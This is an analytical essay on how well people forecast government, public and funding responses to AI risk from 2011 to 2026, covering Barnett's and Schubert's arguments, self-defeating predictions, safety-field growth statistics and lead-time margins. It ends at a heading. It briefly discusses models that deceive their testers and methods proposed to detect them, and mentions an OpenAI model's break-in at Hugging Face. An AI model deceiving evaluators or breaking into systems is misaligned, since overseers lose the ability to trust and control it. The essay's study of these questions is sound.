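By the end of 2023, the people who had expected governments to ignore AI risk were mostly wrong, and MIRI, the best known of them, admitted it was surprised. Matthew Barnett offered an explanation on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order. He wrote that many stories about AI disaster rely on what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. In these stories, society fails to see the danger until it is too late, or sees it and does little, unless a few safety researchers prevent the disaster with some dramatic act. Barnett's examples included Hobbhahn's story of quickly forgotten incidents.

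### A brain in a box in a basement

Barnett thought the premise was most apparent in an older view of how AI would arrive. In June 2011 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, described the question as whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued that they would. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

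In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky said he tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. He described a small team, much like the AI teams of the time, that has some deep insights, combines them with published ones and builds a machine clever enough to reprogram itself. He guessed that the field still needed about ten major insights. He expected the decisive machine to be the first working prototype, running on a processor about as fast as the one in his laptop. He did not worry much about government projects, because as far as he could tell "what happens when the government tries to develop AI is nothing".

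The leading AI models came from companies worth tens of billions of dollars, which sold them to the public and advertised every improvement. Once that was clear, one of the main reasons to expect neglect no longer held. Neglect would have been a sensible forecast if AI had been developed in obscurity, because legislators cannot regulate a project they have never heard of, and voters have no reason to care about a technology that has not yet affected their lives.

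A commenter on Barnett's essay pointed out that Yudkowsky had separated the question of how fast a machine could become superhuman from the question of who would build it and against how many competitors. Yudkowsky also had reasons for pessimism that did not depend on AI being built in a basement. In a 2013 post, he warned that people waiting for some critical event to convince everyone would still not be believed after it happened.

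Some people also still defend the basement scenario, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within a very short time. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, returned to it in 2025 in *Foom & Doom 1*. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, reports that Byrnes puts the chance of doom at 90% and expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous. The threat would then come from a later kind of AI that learns more as a brain does. If he is right, governments have been focusing on the wrong systems. The European rules, for example, identify the riskiest models by the enormous computing power used to train them, and a system built in a basement would fall far below the threshold.

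### Barnett's own forecast

Barnett thought regulation would happen by default, for three reasons. AI would improve noticeably over years, so people would have time to see how it fails. People think ahead and often take advice from experts. And not wanting to be killed by a machine is a natural concern that requires no special training. He expected governments to regulate AI as they had regulated earlier technologies, and to tighten the rules as the systems grew more powerful.

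Barnett then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, which policies he still did not expect to see. Habryka named tests that would work even on a model trying to deceive its testers. Barnett disagreed. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, rising to 75% to 94% if AI transformed the world before then. Testers might put a model in a simulated world, or make it "drunk" by altering its internal numbers and then question it. They might also use a second model as a lie detector, search the model's workings for hidden motives, or create many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one would expose the rest. Barnett did not claim that any of these methods was foolproof.

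This forecast is far more precise than anything the pessimists offered, but its wide range makes it hard to score. If the rules appear, the Brier score would be 0.16 at the lower end of the range and 0.01 at the upper end. If they do not, it would be 0.36 at the lower end and 0.81 at the upper end. Someone will also have to judge whether a weak test counts as "sensible".

With about eight years left, no American rule meets the description. CAISI tests new models under voluntary agreements, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described its focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which leaves out deception. Trump's June 2026 order came somewhat closer to making testing compulsory than its text suggests. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that some people involved had pushed for compulsory testing, and that the investor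 David Sacks, a former White House adviser, had secured a voluntary version. Of the bills before Congress in December, the SAFE AI Act would do most to fulfill Barnett's forecast. Hashim and colleagues note that it would require models to meet government safety standards, while the other two bills leave the testing to independent organizations. If Congress created a regulator with those powers, that regulator could require tests for deception.

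Forecasters disagree about how likely compulsory AI testing is. In early 2026, Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* listed a question worded very much like Barnett's at 82%. A few months later, 34 Metaculus forecasters gave only a 45% chance that the United States would, before 2035, require some AI systems to be tested for global catastrophic risks. Only the second question requires accredited evaluators, which explains some of the gap. Still, 82% looks too high, because it is hard to see why compulsory tests for one particular danger should be so much more likely than compulsory tests for catastrophe in general.

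### Why people expect others to sleepwalk

Schubert made the general form of Barnett's argument seven years earlier in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), observing that forecasters often leave out what people will do to avoid a disaster. Karl Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing effective to head off a revolution. Others made the same mistake about natural resources and the Y2K computer bug.

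Schubert saw two causes. The first is that extending a trend takes much less mental effort than working out how people will try to stop it. The second is that people slide between predicting and warning without noticing, so a sentence that was fair as a warning looks too gloomy when read as a prediction.

A commenter replied with disasters that people had plenty of time to prevent. In 1914 diplomats had more than a month to stop a European war. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet the crew did not fill the lifeboats. Before the crash of 2008, traders took reckless risks because they assumed the monetary authorities had solved the problem of recessions. Schubert answered that he had never denied that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, only claimed that they do so less often than others expect. A counterexample therefore has to include someone who predicted action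 and was wrong. The traders of 2008 fit well, because they relied on the authorities to cope. The *Titanic* fits only if someone expected a calm evacuation.

Both sides were choosing which cases to cite. Another commenter suggested settling the matter by collecting a representative sample of warnings and checking how each turned out, but said this would be hard. Nobody in the discussion had such a sample. Even familiar examples are hard to classify. One participant cited Thomas Malthus as a failed prophet of famine, and another replied that Malthus had said food would run out if the population grew without limit, which it has not done.

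### Five conditions, applied to AI

In response to the comments, Schubert listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. He suspected that people do not distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and those that do not, so each danger needs its own assessment.

Sleepwalking into a catastrophe is likely when it comes too fast for anyone to react. So far, AI has developed slowly enough for governments to respond. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a LessWrong post, counts the days from ChatGPT's release to the first official responses. Italy took about 120 days, China had rules for generative AI after 258, Biden's order came after 334, and European negotiators settled their act after 373. Italy was quickest because it used a privacy law it already had. Some of Barnett's readers feared that progress could become much faster once AI can improve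 itself without human help. A four-month response would be too slow if that last stage took only weeks.

People also fail to act when they cannot tell whether a catastrophe is coming. Habryka's point was that anyone can see AI becoming more capable, but a model that deceives its testers will look safe to them. One reader who had welcomed Biden's order doubted that officials could write good tests for deception, because researchers use the word for several different things and each might need a different test.

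The third condition is that the danger is visible but voters have more pressing worries. This seems to be changing. In December 2026, a poll for Transformer, Hashim and colleagues' newsletter, found that voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown of AI. But people can favour a slowdown and still choose a candidate based on other issues, such as food prices.

The fourth condition, conflict and free-riding, clearly applies. Companies and countries are racing one another, and each would benefit from a rival's restraint without having to hold back itself. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for withdrawing its promise to pause.

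The last condition is that the problem is technically harder than people thought. Nobody knows yet whether this is true of alignment. Barnett expected evidence of its difficulty to accumulate as researchers built small deceptive models to study, and he expected regulators to adapt. That would work as long as the failures appear in the laboratory before anywhere more dangerous.

Schubert noted that the first three conditions are about seeing a disaster in time and the last two are about being able to act. For AI, the first three are mostly favourable, but the last two are not. This fits the record since 2023 fairly well, because governments noticed the danger quickly and then found it hard to restrain anybody.

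### Forecasts that change their own odds

Schubert's second cause implies that a public forecast of disaster may prove wrong because it prompts the work that prevents the disaster. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay that builds on Schubert's, describes how this happens with climate change, floods and pandemics.

Suppose a water company publishes a forecast of the chance that a city's reservoir will run dry next summer. If the forecast is 0%, nobody saves water, and the true chance is 60%. For every ten points the company adds to the forecast, worried people save enough water to cut the true chance by five points.

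| Published forecast | True chance after people react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

The company's engineers calculate a 60% chance, assuming people behave as usual. Publishing that figure lowers the true chance to 30%. If the company then corrects the forecast to 30%, people relax and the true chance rises to 45%. The only forecast that stays accurate once published is 40%.

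A commenter on the essay pointed out that if people react smoothly, there is always a forecast that stays accurate after they react to it. The true chance cannot be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some point in that range. If people react suddenly, an accurate forecast may not exist. Suppose the city does nothing about forecasts under 50%, which leaves the risk at 60%, and rations water at 50% or above, which cuts the risk to 10%. Any forecast the company publishes will then be wrong.

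In the table, an accurate forecast leaves the city with a 40% chance of dry taps, while a wildly exaggerated one would reduce it to 10%. Schubert thought this temptation to exaggerate might be why people predict disasters instead of merely warning of them. The essay recommends publishing conditional forecasts, such as 60% if nobody saves water and 10% if everybody does. Both figures stay true whatever people decide, and the difference between them shows how much the city's efforts matter.

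A forecast of neglect can also make neglect more or less likely. An activist who hears that governments will never listen may campaign harder or give up. One reader of Barnett's essay thought that many early safety advocates, especially those close to MIRI, had avoided politics and assumed society would not react at all. If so, they made neglect a little more likely by expecting it. Schubert warned that optimistic predictions can also defeat themselves. Barnett's claim that regulation comes by default would be less likely to hold if the people pressing for it believed him and stopped.

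### The technology or the advocates

Barnett argued that impressive language models, rather than any special push by effective altruists, had probably caused the events of 2023, because those events followed the models so closely. *Exploring Known Unknowns* offers some support. It lists regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, which rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 a month after it. Its author knew of no direct regulatory response to earlier breakthroughs that impressed specialists, such as AlphaGo in 2016. Press coverage was unusually favourable during the increase, so alarming news stories are less likely to have caused it. But the statistical tests could not show whether public attention led to regulation or whether laws, news and AI itself were simply all rising together.

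In a reply to Barnett, a commenter objected that none of these policies had "just happened". The commenter said that people had put a huge amount of work into them, that many of those people belonged to the wider safety community, and that the situation would have been very different without them. The timing of the policies cannot refute this, because if campaigners prepare for years and then suddenly gain an audience, the results will still appear when the audience does.

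The discussion used China to test how much safety advocates mattered, because fear of extinction from AI was less common and less influential there. According to the commenter, China introduced rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022. In 2023 it added rules for generative AI that required companies to evaluate their training data and attack their own models to find faults. The European Commission had also proposed its AI Act before concern about extinction was widespread. So governments were willing to regulate AI without much help from safety advocates.

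The comparison with China does not show that governments would have regulated AI for the same reasons. The Chinese tests checked for very different kinds of misbehaviour and did not focus on catastrophe. Such worries did exist in China, although the evidence is from earlier papers. Another commenter quoted a 2018 Chinese standards paper that called for regulating AI systems that might threaten humanity, and a 2019 one that mentioned self-improving algorithms. Western work on testing models may also have reached Chinese officials, although the commenter who proposed the comparison thought they had more likely seen testing as common sense. The same commenter agreed that people worried about extinction had strongly influenced key parts of Biden's order, and thought that without them American policy would have looked more like the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

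Events in Washington have since provided a better test, because the administration was openly hostile to safety advocates in 2025. By April 2026 the technology had changed, but the advocates were still making the same arguments. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traced the alarm in Washington to Anthropic's announcement that it was limiting the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. This favours Barnett's view, though not entirely, because people worried about AI had founded Anthropic, and a less worried company might have sold the model without saying much about the danger.

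The form of the response also had precedents. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) observed that the 30-day review closely mirrored the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked, except that it was voluntary. The testing began at the institute Biden's officials set up. However, when CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026) treated them as an American turn towards Chinese practice. Perhaps any government that fears a product would ask to examine it before release.

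Governments probably acted when they did because of the technology, and advocates probably influenced what governments did, especially where a text mentions loss of control. The advocates' influence is less certain because the evidence for it is a few documents whose wording resembles what advocates had been writing, which does not prove that advocates shaped them. Drafting records and interviews with the officials who wrote those passages would be much better evidence.

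How harshly to judge the pessimists depends on who or what caused the response. If the technology caused it, they misunderstood how people behave when a danger becomes visible, and nothing excuses their forecasts of neglect. If advocates caused it, the pessimists may have been right that nobody would act without being pushed. Even then, an unconditional forecast of neglect was wrong, because predicting what society will do includes predicting what its advocates will do. Pessimists who campaigned successfully deserve thanks, but their forecasts should still be scored poorly. Only those who said at the time that governments would do nothing unless someone made them can claim to have been right.

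### The charge of crying wolf

Pessimists are also accused of the opposite, causing too much alarm. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, raised this with a panel of AI experts in late 2024, saying that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended.

One safety advocate looked for the false alarms by asking on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and reported in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum that none of the answers qualified. Several supposed examples were proposals for regulation, which may be prudent even if disaster is unlikely. OpenAI delayed releasing its model GPT-2 in 2019 because it was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not the end of the world. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast of smarter-than-human AI within 5 to 20 years cannot be proved wrong before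 2043.

This answers the narrow charge reasonably well, though the search was modest, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the writer's followers were mostly sympathetic. The search also found some embarrassing examples. In 2023 the think tank The Future Society proposed strict duties for models that it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Its category started at 10²³ training operations, and Meta had already released a model above that line for free. The writer conceded that the charge will be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within at most ten years.

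In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Anton Leicht, a researcher on AI policy, accepted that advocates usually hedge their warnings. But in short meetings and press reports the hedges are lost, and people remember the most frightening scenario. He thought talk of AI-designed pathogens had left some officials with more urgency than the evidence justified, so advocates lost credibility when later evidence suggested the current risk was limited. Premature laws also impose burdens immediately but bring benefits later, which gives opponents time to organize. He was not convinced that two years of campaigning had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely.

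Leicht was right that Biden's order was in danger, since Trump revoked it seven weeks later. He was also right to single out the safety institutes as the most durable achievement, because the American one still existed when the White House wanted models tested. His worry about advocates' credibility has held up less well. California passed a safety law within a year of his article, and in 2026 even a hostile administration responded to warnings about hacking once a company could show officials what its model could do.

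### Whether the reversals of 2025 changed the score

For about a year, the forecasts of neglect seemed to have been right after all. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) reports that only four of the thirty members of the Canadian government's task force on AI strategy, including the author, focused on safety. According to the author, the rest had come to talk about growth.

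Pessimists had feared this kind of failure, but they mostly expected it to happen because officials would not understand the danger or would not believe in it until too late. In 2025 American officials had heard the arguments and inherited a working policy, but they scrapped it because they wanted faster growth and a lead over China. The pessimists therefore deserve some credit for doubting that governments would act well, but little for their explanation. Vinge came closer to the reason in 1993, when he thought that competition would prevail even if governments were frightened.

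Barnett was also too optimistic. He had written that society would treat AI with something approaching the attention and diligence it deserved, and had expected rules to become stricter as AI became more capable. In 2025 the federal rules disappeared even as AI became more capable. He did foresee that politicians might regulate badly, and gave the example of a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to break digital locks even when the copying itself was lawful. But he did not discuss the possibility that a new president would repeal a reasonable law. The dislike of regulation has also persisted. At the signing of the September 2026 accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

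Over the three years, Barnett's forecast of the direction still looks more accurate than the forecast of neglect. Europe and California have binding rules that did not exist when he wrote, and Congress is considering stricter ones. His advice has held up less well. He urged advocates to spend less effort on broad public campaigns and more on making sure the coming rules were well designed, which assumes that rules will keep coming. One of his readers replied that the trend might stall or even reverse unless people worried about AI kept pushing, and that reader was right about 2025.

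## How well advocates foresaw the growth of their own movement

If new rules are made only while advocates press for them, the movement's future size and funding matter. A movement-building forecast is a claim about how many researchers, how much money, how many officials or how much public support a cause will gain, and by when. Forecasts with both a number and a date are hard to find, even though a movement's growth should be easier to forecast than government action, since the forecasters know the people involved and sometimes control the money.

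### What advocates expected

An early expectation about funding came from Holden Karnofsky, who would soon have money to give away. In the January 2014 discussion recorded in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would have to control before he tried to fund work on dangers such as engineered diseases and AI. Karnofsky answered, "less than Good Ventures has", meaning the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He added that they would probably do something, but that it depended on what further study showed.

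Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky founded with Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and which is now called Coefficient Giving, became the largest funder of AI safety. But Karnofsky's prediction gave no sum or year, and he was partly describing his own plans, which is much easier than predicting what strangers will do.

The first numerical forecast appeared in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Seb Farquhar. It put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017, which Farquhar called a very loose guess. He said little about 2018 except that funding might drop sharply because several academic grants ended that year. An essay called *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* argued that the field could have used $10 million to $25 million well in 2016, between one and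 a half and four times what it spent.

Others studied how movements grow but did not forecast the size of this one. In 2017 Muehlhauser, by then at Open Philanthropy, published case studies of small fields, including geriatrics, cryonics and nanotechnology. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences and professorships, had often worked. He also found that advocates of cryonics and nanotechnology had sought press coverage before doing much technical work, and had antagonized the scientists closest to their subject.

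The Oxford mathematician and effective altruist Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that a movement's eventual size depends on how many people have heard of it and how favourably they view it. Publicity can make more people aware of a movement but less favourable towards it, leaving it smaller in the long run.

It is very hard to predict a movement's eventual size from its early growth, as a standard S-shaped growth curve shows. If a movement starts with N₀ people, grows at rate r and can never exceed a ceiling K, its size after t years is K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−rt)). A movement that starts with 400 people and has a growth rate of 0.4 will have about 910 people after three years if its ceiling is 2,000, and about 1,320 if its ceiling is 200,000. A careless count could hide that difference. After ten years, the movement will have about 1,860 people with the lower ceiling and 19,700 with the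 higher one.

The best-documented forecast of staff numbers came in 2022, when Stephen McAleese published *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. Its model implied 484 full-time technical staff in 2025. He counted 604 that year, so the forecast was about 20% too low.

### Counting the people and the money

McAleese's newer count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), covers policy, governance and advocacy as well as technical research. He also tracks funding in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which he updated in January 2025. Together with Farquhar's figures, these two sources give a rough history of the field.

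| Year | Estimate | How the author made it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Mainstream computer science that might help |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Budgets of more than 50 organizations, with company researchers costed at $300,000 each | The same, and near-term AI policy |
| 2022 | 400 staff, 300 of them technical | List of organizations with estimated staff | Organizations he had not yet found |
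| 2024 | $111 million | Grants by the main funders | Safety teams inside companies, Britain's AI institute and most university research |
| 2025 | 1,100 staff, 600 of them technical | Staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, then an intuitive guess | Company staff who work on safety part of the time |

From 2022 to 2025, total staff grew by about 40% a year. Technical staff grew by 26% a year and non-technical staff by 71%, though the non-technical group started with only 100 people.

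Some of this growth comes from counting differently. The Leverhulme Centre, a research centre in Cambridge, was counted as 5 people in the discussion of the 2022 estimate because many of its fellows worked elsewhere, but McAleese counted it as 25 in 2025. The 2025 total also includes about 135 people at the British and American government institutes and the European AI Office, none of which existed in 2022. These people are as much a part of the government response as of the movement that called for it. Without them, growth falls to about 34% a year.

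Readers also found undercounts. Several thought the estimates of 40 safety researchers at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind were too low. One noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising. In 2022 he put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50, but by 2025 he put it at more than 100. The reader suspected that McAleese was always late to notice people, in which case the true number today could be one and a half times or twice his figure.

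McAleese explained that his new model assumes every organization has always had as many staff as it has now. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded. This overstates the early numbers and makes long-run growth look slower than it was, so his fitted rate of 21% a year for technical staff since 2010 is probably too low.

Spending grew faster than staff, nearly doubling each year from 2014 to 2016. McAleese estimates that company teams cost about $32 million a year. Adding this to the 2024 grants gives roughly $143 million, so spending has grown about 47% a year since 2016. At that rate, spending in 2017 would have been $9.6 million, so Farquhar's $10.5 million looks like a good guess, though the $9.6 million is itself an interpolation.

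Investment in AI was also growing quickly. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* estimated that share deals with AI startups totaled about $5 billion in 2016, after recent growth of around 50% a year. A longer series in Stanford's *AI Index* shows corporate investment in AI rising about thirteenfold between 2014 and 2024, to $252 billion, or some 29% a year. Safety spending grew faster, rising about eightyfold over the same decade, but in 2024 companies still invested roughly $1,800 in AI for every dollar anyone spent on making it safe.

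One reader of McAleese's funding post had projected $189 million for 2024. That included $50 million for company teams and the British government, which McAleese's total of $111 million excludes. Without that $50 million, the projection was still a quarter too high. The largest single error concerned the Future of Life Institute, a charity that had received a cryptocurrency donation nominally worth $600 million. The reader expected it to give $30 million, but it gave about $5 million. Another reader had objected that the institute did not know how to spend its money. The forecast of staff was too low and the forecast of money too high, but two forecasts are too few to show a pattern.

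### Windfalls and a collapse

Much of the movement's money has come from a few people whose fortunes rose or fell suddenly. In 2017, people who had grown rich in a cryptocurrency boom gave money to MIRI, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. In February 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by the effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, set up its Future Fund. McAleese estimates that the fund gave $32 million to AI safety by August. FTX went bankrupt in November, and many recipients had to return their grants.

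The larger loss was money that people had expected and never received. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put it at several hundred million dollars a year across all the causes the fund supported. None of the forecasts above allowed for such a loss. Nobody could reasonably have been expected to predict the month of the collapse, but anyone could see that much of the movement's future depended on one young company in a volatile business. The number of safety staff still grew faster after the collapse than McAleese had projected before it.

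The same kind of dependence has returned on a larger scale. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure is a modelled projection that assumed both Anthropic and OpenAI would sell shares to the public, which Anthropic has since done. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated that Coefficient Giving donated around $1 billion to all causes in 2025. If 1% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, it would be more than three times all the grants McAleese counted for 2024.

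This time some people are asking in advance what would happen if the money disappeared. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a few informed people how likely the leading laboratories were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported getting an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, and would personally have guessed higher if anything. Another thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. Critics would also depend on the success of the companies they criticize. Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan observed that such independent scrutiny is coming to depend on AI companies' share prices.

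### Positions first, policies later

For several years effective altruists encouraged one another to take jobs in government and policy institutes before they knew what they would do there. The former recruiter for a secret research programme, who had changed their mind about the fire alarm essay, was pessimistic about this strategy from about 2018 to 2021 because they knew of no policy that seemed likely to help. The recruiter had more sympathy for people who admitted that they were carrying out the first half of a plan and hoping somebody else would supply the second.

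Their broader complaint was that the movement kept gathering people, money and influence on the assumption that it would use them well. They described people campaigning for a political candidate while knowing little about him except that he was an effective altruist. People had trusted Bankman-Fried in the same way.

In 2023 officials did ask what to do. In April the US Commerce Department invited the public to suggest ways of holding AI developers accountable, and that autumn Schumer put similar questions to people in person at his forums. By July a group of researchers from policy institutes, universities and the laboratories had proposed safety standards, registration and possibly licences for the most powerful models, which gave the people in policy jobs specific measures to ask for. Biden's reporting rule and the first safety institutes followed within months.

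Researchers had time to develop AI policy partly because they took jobs in the field early. The Centre for the Governance of AI dates from 2018, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, from 2019. If the researchers had waited for a finished policy before taking such jobs, they would have had far less time to develop one, so the strategy worked to that extent.

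The critics were right about the harder part of the problem, since nobody could say which rule would keep a superhuman machine under control. In 2023 advocates asked mostly for information and tests. They also asked for incompatible things, such as a six-month pause and a licensing agency meant to let development continue.

MIRI has since taken nearly the opposite approach, opening with its demand for a worldwide halt. In its 2024 communications plan, MIRI accepts that bluntness may mean fewer invitations for a while, but it does not estimate how many officials it will persuade or by when, which makes the plan hard to test. A commenter complained that the views of MIRI's researchers are hard to test for a similar reason, because they rarely make new predictions about what will happen before a catastrophe.

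### Whether political will is now scarcer than research

In mid-2026 the head of a European think tank argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the movement had plenty of ideas but too few people doing direct outreach. The writer disclosed an interest, since the think tank does this kind of work.

The argument starts with one safety group's ratings of how AI companies manage risk, in which the best company scores 35%. A company that adopted every good practice already in use in the industry would score 59%. The writer concluded that companies lack the will to do what they know how to do, and that only governments can make them. But at least a third of the policymakers the writer had met at international forums had never had a serious conversation about advanced AI. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about 7% raised something like loss of control and under 1% mentioned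 extinction or anything comparable. American groups working on AI governance employed about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

The scores support only part of the conclusion. Political will could raise a company's score from 35% to 59%, but someone still has to work out how to earn the other 41 points. Will is scarcer than research if the known measures would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. But if alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks, a government that was fully convinced today could demand little except a halt.

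The writer also reported that 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number was doubling about every five and a half months. If a handful means five, the number has doubled three times in about forty months, or once every thirteen months, so the faster rate can only describe recent growth. If that rate continued, all 535 members would have discussed these subjects publicly within 21 months.

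Dean Ball, a policy analyst who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, fears that this kind of campaigning will lead governments to act early and lock in bad rules. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, warns that alarming people without giving them a concrete proposal can lead to more laboratories and more racing, as happened with OpenAI. Critics also object that organizations known for advocacy may be excluded from technical discussions. The writer replied that advocates now have concrete requests, and that different groups can take the insider and outsider roles. Both replies are reasonable, but neither answers Ball, who disagrees mostly because he thinks a catastrophe is much less likely.

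The strongest objection is that political will may grow without much help. The writer partly conceded that Mythos may have done more to make politicians aware of cyberattacks than every civil society group combined, though it did little for their understanding of loss of control. A report in October suggested that the political balance was shifting. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to AI regulation, started in 2025 with over $100 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) recalled in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had looked set to "bulldoze" its way through the 2026 elections. Less than three weeks before the vote, it reported no new donations for the quarter, and funds that favour AI safety had become a major force. Curi (2026) described the same growth in pro-safety funding in *AI safety money floods into political races*. But this money buys advertisements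 aimed at voters, whereas the think tank's head wanted to reach the few hundred officials who make the decisions.

### Fast machines and a slow public

People who study AI forecasts have mostly found that forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in one survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

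Todd's scored forecasts cannot show whether people who underestimated AI progress also underestimated the public's reaction, because they concern test results, revenue and the use of AI at work, not voters or governments. The ten predictions that Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, checked in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) cannot show this either, because they were all about tasks such as playing video games and organizing parties.

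A survey from the end of 2024 asked the same people about both. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed answers from 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The respondents are a fair stand-in for safety advocates, though most were early in their careers.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
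|---|---|---|---|
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Revenue was nearly twice its forecast, while public concern was less than a third of its forecast. The revenue forecast was too low partly because it started from an outdated figure; the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. No similar problem explains the error about public concern. A few people forecast public concern above 5%, and some of them expected lost jobs and worries about safety to alarm the public within the year.

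Naming a single most important problem is a demanding test, so the result is compatible with polls in which most people say they want AI regulated. But it shows that advocates can overestimate how quickly others will share their priorities, although MIRI had underestimated this for politicians in 2023.

The State of AI Report, an annual industry review whose editors were not campaigning about safety, forecast public feeling better than the advocates did. It predicted that local opposition to data centres would sway some American elections in 2026, and its editors have since graded this as correct. They grade their own forecasts, but not always favourably, as they counted only 33 of the 69 they scored as clear hits. Those voters were reacting to buildings planned near their homes, which are easier to picture than an AI system escaping human control.

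One of the most accurate forecasters in the 2024 survey expected only a small rise in public concern during 2026. The forecaster's median estimate was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the top problem in December 2026, with a one-in-five chance of 7% or more. A forecast of 2% had proved too high for 2025.

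## How much lead time research and rules need

Slow growth in public concern does little harm if there is plenty of time left to respond. The time to spare, or margin, is a simple sum:

margin = date of danger − date attention arrives − time needed to build a response

If governments start paying attention in 2023 and an adequate response takes 12 years to build, the response will be ready in 2035. That is five years early if dangerous AI arrives in 2040, but three years too late if it arrives in 2032. Delaying dangerous AI by a year helps as much as persuading governments a year sooner or building the response a year faster.

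Nobody knows when AI could become dangerous, and forecasts change a lot. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recorded that forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2041, and that Ajeya Cotra had recently moved her median date for AI that transforms the world from 2050 to 2040. Her revision reduced the estimated time left to prepare by as much as a ten-year delay by every government would have. These forecasts are only a rough guide to when AI could become dangerous, because a system could cause a catastrophe before it matched people at everything, or match them without ever causing one.

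The range of a forecast matters as well as its average. Suppose two officials know that the response will be ready in 2035, and both expect dangerous AI five years later, in 2040. One is sure of the 2040 date to within three years, and so is sure the response will be ready in time. The other thinks any year from 2025 to 2055 is equally likely, which leaves a one-in-three chance that the danger comes first.

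A response can also take longer than it looks, because some rules depend on research. A law requiring companies to test their models for deception is of little use until a good test exists. If the test takes six years to develop and the law takes three years to pass, the response takes nine years if legislators wait for the test, and six if they prepare the law in the meantime.

### How long attention took

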